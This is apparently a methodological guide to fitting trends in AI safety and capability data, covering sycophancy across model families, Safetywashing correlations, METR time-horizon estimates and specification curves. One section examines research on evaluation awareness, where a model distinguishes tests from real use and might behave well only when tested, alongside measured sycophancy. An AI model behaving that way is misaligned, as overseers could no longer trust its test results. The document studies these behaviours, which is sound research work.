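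The slope is much less certain than the individual rates. A straight line fitted to the four points rises by 6.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 15.2. The interval is wide because fitting a line to four points leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating how far models typically fall from it. Testing more prompts would make the four rates more precise but would not increase the number of models.

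Across the four points, the larger Gemma-3 models gave more unsafe answers to these requests, but we can't conclude that size was the cause, because each size had one training run and Google may have given some sizes more safety training than others. Deniz and colleagues also favoured requests on which a panel of other models disagreed, which tends to widen the gaps between models. On an older, fixed set of tests, Gemma-3's safety score fell only from 93.3 percent for the smallest model to 92.2 percent for the largest.

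Other families in the same study showed different trends. The rate fell from 2.9 percent in OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters to 0.6 percent in the one with 120 billion, and it stayed between 0.9 and 1.4 percent in Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In Llama 3, the 70-billion model was less safe than the 8-billion one, but the two smallest models did not fit that pattern. Comparisons with Gemma-3 need care because its percentages by category are consistent with 118 cybersecurity requests, while those of the other models are consistent with 151. Either the requests or the way they were sorted must have differed.

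### How pooling families can reverse a trend

Drawing one line through all the models from several small families can be misleading. Suppose family A has models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and family B has models with 10 billion and 100 billion. The invented figures are percentages of sycophantic answers.

| | Size 1 | Size 10 | Size 100 |
|--|--|--|--|
| Family A | 30 | 25 | |
| Family B | | 55 | 50 |

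Within each family, sycophancy falls by 5 points per tenfold increase in model size. The least-squares line through all four models rises by 10 points per tenfold increase, because family B's models are larger on average and more sycophantic. At the one size the families share, B's sycophancy is 30 points higher.

The pooled slope is a weighted average of two different slopes:

pooled slope = *w* × (slope within families) + (1 − *w*) × (slope between family averages),

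where *w* is the share of the variation in log size that lies within families. Here the family averages are 27.5 and 52.5 percent, one tenfold step apart, so the slope between them is 25. Half of the variation in size lies within families, which gives 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 25 = 10. The bias is worst when each family covers a narrow range of sizes and the families sit at different points on the axis. It disappears if every family has the same sizes, because the family averages then all fall at the same size.

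The usual remedy is to give each family its own starting level:

*y* = α_f + β log₁₀(size),

where α_f is the level for family *f* and β is a slope common to all families. In the example, β comes out at −5 and the 30-point difference goes into the α terms. This correction suits a claim about the effect of size. For a claim about the models on sale, the rising line correctly describes these four.

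Even a very high correlation between size and behavior can reflect differences between model families. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between log size and sycophancy in small models that handle images. The published *p*-value of 0.002 corresponds to six models, which come from more than one family. With so few models, an analyst can hardly separate the effect of size from the effect of how the smallest models were built. *SyPS* (2026), which measured how strongly social cues in a prompt sway a model, found the smallest effect in its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, but effects varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion.

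A pooled trend sometimes also holds within model families. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 17 models reversed their stance and found that more capable models did so less often. The rate also fell within families, from 55.7 to 47.3 to 16.0 percent across three Mistral models of increasing size, and from 51.7 to 8.1 percent between two sizes of Gemma 2. Pooling therefore did not create the direction of the trend, but it may have changed the slope, since the GPT and Gemini models averaged 12 and 11 percent while the open Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models averaged 30 to 40 percent.

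Analysts should also separate base models from assistants. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They kept questions whose correct answer the model already preferred, then added pressure towards a wrong answer, such as an expert's endorsement. Their regression gives each family its own baseline and lets the effect of size differ between base models and assistants, but assumes that this effect doesn't vary by family.

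Larger models generally gave way less often. Assistant training could make small models easier to sway but usually made large ones more robust. A sample with mostly base models at one end of the size range and mostly assistants at the other would therefore give a misleading slope, even within a single family.

De Marez and colleagues also explain how a larger model can change its answer less often under pressure even when the pressure shifts its preference more. A model changes its answer only if the shift exceeds its original lead for the correct answer. Suppose a small model starts with a lead of 1.0, measured in log-odds, and pressure shifts it by 1.2, so its answer changes. A larger model starts with a lead of 2.0 and shifts by 1.5, so it keeps its answer despite the larger shift. Base models in the study followed this pattern: as size increased, their leads grew and their sensitivity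 to pressure rose slightly. In assistants, the leads grew faster and sensitivity fell. Whether sycophancy rises with size in base models can therefore depend on whether analysts measure how often answers change or how far preferences shift.

### Parameters, compute and release date

The number of parameters is the simplest measure of model size, but developers often keep it secret, as Google does for Gemini and OpenAI does for most of its models. Even a published count can be ambiguous, because some models use only part of their network for each token and so have both a total parameter count and a smaller active count. The Qwen3.5 results from Deniz and colleagues show how much the choice between the two counts can matter.

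| Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Unsafe answers (percent) |
|--|--|--|
| 4 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.30 |
| 27 | 27 | 0.90 |
| 35 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 122 | 10 | 1.13 |

The rate falls, rises and falls again when plotted against total parameters, but never rises when plotted against active parameters (1.41, 1.41, 1.30, 1.13 and 0.90 percent). Chance could account for the second trend, even though it would look convincing on a graph, because the highest and lowest rates differ by only nine answers out of 1,768. An analyst who picks the measure of size after seeing both plots is choosing which of these patterns to report.

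Training compute reflects both a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses 7.2 × 10²³ operations, while one with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens uses 8.4 × 10²³. The second model has almost nine times as many parameters but uses only 17 percent more compute, so comparing the two can reveal a lot about the effect of parameter count but almost nothing about the effect of compute. This formula usually leaves out assistant training, which may affect sycophancy more than its share of compute would suggest. Outsiders can rarely calculate training compute for commercial models.

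The release date is almost always public, so it is the easiest axis to use for commercial models. However, comparing models by release date mixes the effects of everything that changes between releases, including size, data, safety training and the developer's priorities. In the Gemini audit, average sycophancy was 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.83 in 2.5 and 1.48 in 3.0. Those figures show whether the products are improving, but not how much size contributed.

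Models in a comparison that appears to vary only size can also differ in release date. Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025), in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, restricted their study to Llama 3 to keep architecture and training text the same. The models' task was to classify posts about mental health as safe, borderline or unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy without examples (percent) |
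|--|--|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66.1 |

All of the improvement comes at the last step, where the release changes as well as the size. The 70-billion-parameter model may be better because it is larger, because Meta trained it later and differently, or both. Testing the 70-billion version of Llama 3.1 would separate these explanations, since the 8-billion model is also from Llama 3.1.

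### Capability scores and *Safetywashing*

A general capability score lets analysts include models whose size and compute are secret. The best-known use of one in safety research is in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. If they don't, a developer could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

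They collected the scores of 24 base models and 22 assistants on 14 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of tests. From these correlations they derived a set of weights, called the first principal component. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its test results, which captures as much of the shared variation as one score can. The score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among assistants and 72 percent among base models, and its correlation with the logarithm of training compute was 0.96 in both groups.

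Next they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. They set the signs so that a positive correlation means more capable models are safer. The benchmarks fell into three groups:

- **Improves with scale.** Among assistants, the correlation was 0.83 for TruthfulQA and 0.80 for a test of moral judgement.
- **Improves with tuning.** On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −0.25 among base models and 0.55 among assistants.
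- **Unsolved by scaling.** The correlation was close to zero for some benchmarks and negative for others, including −0.73 for sycophancy among assistants.

Ren and colleagues recommend concentrating safety research on the third group, since the first may take care of itself as models improve.

The sycophancy result has not held up as a general rule. The later comparison of 17 models found a strong correlation between higher capability and less sycophancy. It took its capability scores from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If voters like being agreed with, sycophantic models should score higher, which would weaken this correlation. The two studies differ in their models, their tests of sycophancy and their capability scores, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Newer assistants may also have had more training against flattery. The Gemini audit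 found neither trend. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.0 Pro, the score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 62.1 to 91.9 percent, while the sycophancy score barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.42.

The method has limits that would apply to any behaviour. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations depend on which models and capability tests they include. If all 22 assistants took the sycophancy test, the 95 percent interval around −0.73 would run from about −0.88 to −0.45. It should be wider than that, because models from the same family are not independent. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the change. If sycophancy rose with every step up in capability, but only from 10 to 11 percent overall, the correlation would still be −1.

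Some of the correlations are close to automatic. The WMDP benchmark tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and counts correct answers as unsafe. More capable models answer more of its questions correctly, so a strong negative correlation between capability and safety is expected (−0.87 for biology among assistants). The same problem can affect factual sycophancy, because a model that answers a question more reliably is less likely to change its answer when a user disagrees. An analyst who uses a capability score as the measure of size should check that none of its component tests overlaps with the behaviour being evaluated.

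A capability score suits the question of whether more capable models are safer, regardless of who built them. A developer deciding how much compute to use needs the trend plotted against compute, because converting from a capability score requires a second fitted relationship, which adds error. If the claim doesn't determine which of the available measures to use, plotting the trend against each will show whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

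### Which slope to report

Family-specific slopes are the safest starting point, because they reveal whether there is a common trend to summarise. The analyst fits

*y* = α_f + β_f log₁₀(size),

which gives each family its own level and its own slope. With two or three families, it is best simply to list the slopes with their intervals. Anyone making a claim about one developer's models needs only that developer's slope.

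With more families, the analyst can estimate an average slope and how much the slopes vary around it. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of how models perform across languages, does this with a mixed-effects model, which treats the family slopes as draws from a normal distribution. It notes that omitting the family terms would make the confidence intervals too narrow, because the regression would count related models as independent evidence.

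The invented slopes below, in percentage points per tenfold increase in size, show why the variation across families matters as much as the average. For simplicity, the calculation treats each family's slope as known exactly.

| | Slopes in five families | Average | 95% interval for the average | 95% range for a sixth family |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Behaviour 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 0.2 to 9.8 |
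| Behaviour 2 | −6, −2, 9, 12, 12 | 5 | −5.5 to 15.5 | −21 to 31 |

For behaviour 1, a common slope of 5 is a fair summary, and a sixth developer can expect the behaviour to increase with size. For behaviour 2, the average slope is also 5, but it describes none of the five families and doesn't help a sixth developer predict how the behaviour will change with size. The analyst should therefore report the five slopes and say that the direction depends on the family. The lack of a significant difference between slopes is weak grounds for merging them, because slopes estimated from three or four models each are usually too uncertain for the test to detect a difference.

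In some cases the analyst should not report a slope. If every family contributes just one size, as in many comparisons of flagship models, the data can't separate the effect of size from the effect of developer. If a family has only two models, the difference between their scores is more informative than a slope, which would suggest a regularity that two points can't show. Without known sizes a slope has no unit, so outsiders can report only the score of each Gemini model in each generation. The analyst should also not report a slope when a trend changes direction within a family, as it does on several of the inverse-scaling contest's tasks.

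## Choosing the fitted curve and the threshold

Reporting a slope requires choosing a curve to fit, and forecasting when a risk will arrive also requires choosing a threshold. The best-documented example of both choices concerns an ability rather than a safety failing. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability. METR's chart of rising time horizons has helped prompt calls to slow AI development. METR has also published tests of how much its estimates depend on its own choices.

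### From task results to a doubling time

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, or an estimate where no reliable times exist. Each AI model then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

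The analysis has two steps. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the task's length, measured as the time a human takes to do it, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR then plots the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so the line's slope gives a doubling time.

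The horizon for 80 percent success comes from the same curve:

*h*₈₀ = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

If *h* is 12 hours, the 80 percent horizon is about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6 and 3 hours when β is 1. A METR researcher has pointed out that a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon, because one curve with two parameters has to fit every task.

### Changing the curve for one model

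In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the first step. Its software had applied regularization, a penalty that here discouraged steep slopes and made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less.

METR then tested other choices, mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The logistic curve predicts that a model with a long horizon will almost never fail a very short task, but models sometimes do. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

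METR tried eleven alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. The estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent success and 2 at 80 percent. Estimates for most other models varied less, because more of the tasks were too long for them to complete. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, but several others did about as well, so the data provide little basis for choosing among most of these curves.

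The choice of tasks mattered more for Opus 4.6. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, so models may have seen them in training. When the public tasks were excluded, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent, while most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of the fall came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

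Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimated lengths within a factor of four. In noisy data the largest values tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear. METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6.

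| Analysis | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|--|--|--|
| Standard logistic curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The noise correction is an extrapolation, and METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. But the correction made the choice of curve less important. Four curves gave estimates between about 8 and 12 hours before the correction, and between 6 h 49 min and 7 h 51 min after it.

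METR concluded that reasonable choices generally stay within its confidence intervals, and that the mix of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. Both conclusions fit the table, but the intervals are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the alternatives also shift the estimate in the same direction. Combining the private tasks and the noise correction with either of two other curves gives 5 h 9 min or 5 h 13 min, just below the interval's lower end.

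### Choices that move the level and choices that move the growth rate

A choice that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor changes the level of the trend but not its slope, just as a prompt or scorer that affects all models equally does. For example, METR could have averaged human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean, which would have made them about 25 percent longer. If the increase were the same for tasks of all lengths, every horizon would rise by about 25 percent and the doubling time would stay the same.

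*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this distinction by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through both steps of the analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

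Changing the set of tasks can change both the level and the growth rate of the estimated time horizon. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The figures below are 50 percent horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
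| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for earlier models fell and those for later models rose, so the line became steeper. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A move to different testing software accounted for little of the change, though the two trends also used slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks come from a somewhat different distribution of difficulty, in which case the two suites measure slightly different quantities.

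The first year included in the fit makes an even larger difference. With the new suite, plus older estimates for models that METR did not re-test, the doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, a five-hour horizon would grow in 400 days to 21, 42 and 113 hours, respectively.

Cotra, who works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. Within two months Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she judged her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

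### The tasks and the people who timed them

The most serious doubts about the doubling time concern the longest tasks. METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and had estimated the rest. If those estimates are all too high or all too low, the error mainly affects the newest models.

The people who succeed at hard tasks may also differ from those who succeed at easy ones. If stronger participants attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and METR would have underestimated the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this had happened, and asked METR for the data.

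Growth from 4 minutes to 16 hours is about 7.9 doublings. If the longest tasks took twice as long as recorded, it would be 8.9, which shortens the doubling time by only 11 percent. But growth from 5 hours to 12 is about 1.3 doublings, and the same error at the upper end would make it 2.3. Such an error could therefore invalidate a claim about recent acceleration while changing the long-run trend only slightly. The METR researcher who wrote about the method's limits makes a similar concession about the apparent acceleration in 2025.

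Human time also predicts difficulty better at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

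Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the curves did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The gain came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data, but they warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear among tasks longer than those in the suite, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal it.

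Unlike most work, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. The human participants had about five years' experience on average but no prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Horizons also vary by subject. METR found similar horizons in mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen.

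### Growth curves that agree about the past

The second step of METR's analysis assumes exponential growth. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models from 2019 to early 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. This comparison doesn't rule out the many other curves that could describe the trend.

An independent Bayesian re-analysis fitted four growth curves to METR's newer data. One was exponential, two grew faster than exponentially, and one levelled off. Their predictions of success and failure were almost equally accurate, with a Brier score of 0.067 for all four, but their forecasts differed widely. The curve that levelled off almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually did. A METR researcher replied that the alternatives would probably fit badly if the analysis included models going back to 2019. The analyst added the older models,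 and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

Disagreement between these curves carries over to forecasts built on them. One well-known model of AI timelines has a parameter for how quickly successive doublings get easier or harder. According to METR, changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating the parameter.

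The same exchange raised the question of what an 80 percent horizon means. It could be the task length at which a model has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it succeeds on 80 percent of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second is shorter because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests, which lowers the success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the re-analysis estimated the first at 21 minutes and the second at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published figure of about 15 minutes.

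METR's researchers agreed that the second definition is more useful and replied that their method is closer to it, because it fits the curve to attempts at all the tasks, easy and hard. But a statistician working with METR built another Bayesian model using the same definition and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones, whereas the independent analysis got horizons many times shorter. One likely reason for the difference is that the independent analysis treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Analysts who set a threshold at 80 percent success therefore also need to say how they define it.

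### The estimates of late 2026

By May 2026, models had become too capable for the suite, and METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. On 20 November, it published results from a new suite, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Most human times in the new suite are estimates, so the doubts about long tasks apply more strongly to it.

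The results on tasks that need judgment were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations its own staff could use, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap arises because Naam converts scores on a general capability index into METR horizons and compares them with results on a different kind of task. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged. More troublingly, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more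 slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, benchmark tasks will give the wrong growth rate for ordinary work as well as the wrong level.

A related dispute is whether progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little more than redraw the published graph.

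One of them did so with different subsets of models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that the points also fit well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump happens once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the total.

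A break in a trend can appear on one measure but not on another. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, depart from their earlier trend, but two general capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this difference arises because models vary in how well they use additional output. METR published the hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

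### A power law for evaluation awareness

The same problems arise when fitting a safety property against model size. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which could let it behave well only when tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) claims that evaluation awareness follows a power law in the number of parameters. The paper covers 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and measures awareness with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. It proposes using the fitted law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

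A power law has the form *y* = *aN*^*b*, where *N* is the number of parameters. Suppose *y* is a score for how well a probe separates tests from ordinary use, with a maximum of 1. The invented curves below all have the same values at both ends of the tested range.

| Curve | 0.27 billion | 7 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion | Reaches 0.90 at |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Power law | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 159 billion |
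| Straight line in log size | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 200 billion |
| Logistic curve in log size | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 465 billion |

Within the tested range, the three curves differ by at most about 0.04, a gap that the scatter among 15 models from four families could easily hide. At 700 billion parameters they differ by 0.10, and the power law predicts an impossible score. The model size at which the score reaches 0.90 varies by a factor of almost three across the curves.

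A good fit would therefore show that the score rises with size, but not that it follows a power law. A convincing re-test would fit all three curves to the smaller models, use them to predict the largest models' scores, and estimate a separate slope for each family. It would also need to check what the probe detects. If the test prompts differ from ordinary ones in format, larger models may represent that difference more clearly, and the score would rise even if no model recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave deceptively, so the forecast that Chaudhary and colleagues proposed also depends on how awareness relates to behaviour.

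Performance on a particular task scales predictably less often than such claims suggest. In their 2025 paper *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change how performance scaled. Their cases measured ability, so 39 percent is only a rough guide to how often safety measures will scale predictably.

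### When the trend crosses a threshold

A threshold turns a fitted curve into a date. If the horizon is now *h* and doubles every *D* days, it reaches a threshold *H* after

*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

days. Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards when a model's 50 percent horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of human work. The table starts from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and combines three of METR's estimates of its horizon with the three doubling times given earlier.

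| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|--|--|--|--|
| 11 h 59 min | February 2028 | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| 7 h 11 min | July 2028 | September 2027 | March 2027 |
| 5 h 20 min | October 2028 | November 2027 | April 2027 |

The dates span 21 months. Changing the starting level moves the date by three to eight months, and changing the doubling time moves it by 13 to 18. A higher threshold would increase the effect of the doubling time but not that of the starting level, because every additional doubling takes longer at the slower rate. An analyst who needs a date for a distant threshold should therefore focus mostly on estimating the growth rate, while one who needs to know whether a model has already crossed a threshold should focus mostly on estimating the level.

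New data have already moved such a forecast by years. METR originally projected, from a doubling time of six to seven months, that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2030. A horizon that starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach one month in mid-2027.

The required success rate matters about as much as the choice of curve. In the earlier example, where β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about a tenth of the 50 percent horizon, a difference of 3.3 doublings. If β stays constant and horizons double every 131 days, the 80 percent horizon reaches a given threshold more than 14 months after the 50 percent horizon does. With a β of 1, the delay is less than nine months. The right success rate depends on the danger, and is lower where an attacker can keep retrying. METR does not think its suite can support estimates at 99 percent, which would require about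 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

A developer also has to specify whether a model crosses the threshold when the central estimate reaches it or when the upper end of the confidence interval does. For Opus 4.6, the central estimate was 12 hours and the upper end was 66 hours, a difference of 2.5 doublings. If the interval kept the same proportions and horizons doubled every 131 days, a developer using the upper end would add safeguards more than ten months earlier than one using the central estimate, even with the same data and fitted curve.

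## Running all the combinations and reading the result

After deciding which alternatives are reasonable, the analyst runs every combination and looks at the estimates together. In an invented example, an analyst estimates the slope of sycophancy, in percentage points per tenfold increase in model size. Three model families, two answer formats and two metrics give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications.

### Twelve slopes from one set of answers

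Each family has four sizes, and every model answers each question ten times. The thresholded metric counts a question as sycophantic if more than half of its ten answers agree with the user's mistaken view. The probability metric is the share of the ten answers that agree, averaged over the questions. The slopes are as follows.

| | Multiple choice, thresholded | Multiple choice, probability | Open, thresholded | Open, probability |
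|--|--|--|--|--|
| Family A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Family B | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Family C | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |

Collecting the answers accounts for almost all the cost. Testing twelve models on 500 questions in two formats, with ten samples per question in each format, produces 120,000 answers, which cost $240 at an assumed 0.2 cents each. Both metrics use the same answers, so adding a third metric would cost nothing. Adding a third format would require another 60,000 answers. A second LLM judge for the open questions would need to give 60,000 new verdicts, but no new answers would be needed.

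The table below is the specification curve for these slopes, where M is multiple choice, O is open, T is thresholded and P is probability.

| Slope | −5 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Family | C | C | B | C | B | C | A | B | A | B | A | A |
| Format | O | O | O | M | O | M | O | M | O | M | M | M |
| Metric | P | T | P | P | T | T | P | P | T | T | P | T |

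The median slope is 2, and 8 of the 12 slopes are positive. If each has a standard error of 2, a slope is significant at the 5 percent level when it is above about 3.9 or below about −3.9. By that test, four slopes are significantly positive and one is significantly negative.

The letters under the curve show that family A fills most of the right-hand end and family C most of the left, which is more informative than reporting that sycophancy rises with size in two-thirds of specifications. To measure how much each choice matters, the analyst compares the average slope under each option with the overall average of 2. The families average 6, 2 and −2, the formats 4 and 0, and the metrics 3 and 1. Squaring these differences and adding them up over the twelve specifications gives 128 for family, 48 for format and 12 for metric, out of a total of 188. Family therefore explains 68 percent of the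 spread, format 26 percent and metric 6 percent. Nothing is left over because the invented effects are additive. Real data would leave a remainder from noise and from choices that matter only in combination.

The same twelve numbers support some claims and not others.

| Claim | Result |
|--|--|
| Sycophancy rises with size in family A | Positive in all four specifications, significantly so in three |
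| Family A's slope is at least 2 points | All four estimates exceed 2, but only two of the 95 percent intervals exclude smaller slopes |
| Sycophancy rises with size in every family | Fails, since three of family C's four slopes are negative |
| Sycophancy rises with size on open questions | Depends on the family, and the average is zero |
| Multiple choice gives a steeper upward slope than open questions | Holds in all six comparisons, by 4 points each time |

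Neither the median nor the two-thirds figure describes any of these claims well, and both depend on which families are in the set. Without family C, the median would double to 4 and the share of positive slopes would rise from 67 to 88 percent. A claim about one developer's models depends only on that family's four slopes.

### When the grid is too large

Suppose the analyst also varies the paraphrase, the judge, the fitted curve and the exclusion rule, with three options each. The 12 specifications become 972. Only the paraphrases need new answers, which raises the number of answers from 120,000 to 360,000.

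When running the full grid is not feasible, *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends running a random sample of it. A random 200 of the 972 specifications would estimate the share of positive slopes to within about 7 percentage points. The sample is much less reliable for finding rare exceptions. If only five of the 972 reverse the trend, it will miss all five about a third of the time. Drawing the sample so that every option appears equally often makes the options easier to compare. Changing one choice at a time requires even fewer runs, but it would miss interactions like the one in the fairness multiverse.

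Linde and colleagues also suggest running a small set of the most important combinations, which neuroscientists call a mini-multiverse. They want researchers to preregister that set, because the choice of combinations could itself favour a particular result. A mini-multiverse suits choices that need new answers from expensive models, and random sampling those that need only more computation.

In one case study, six decisions produced 144 versions of an analysis of whether news outlets cover China more when their countries trade more with it. All 144 estimates were positive, as in the original study, but some of the uncertainty intervals included zero. The direction of the result therefore didn't depend on the six decisions, but whether the data ruled out zero did.

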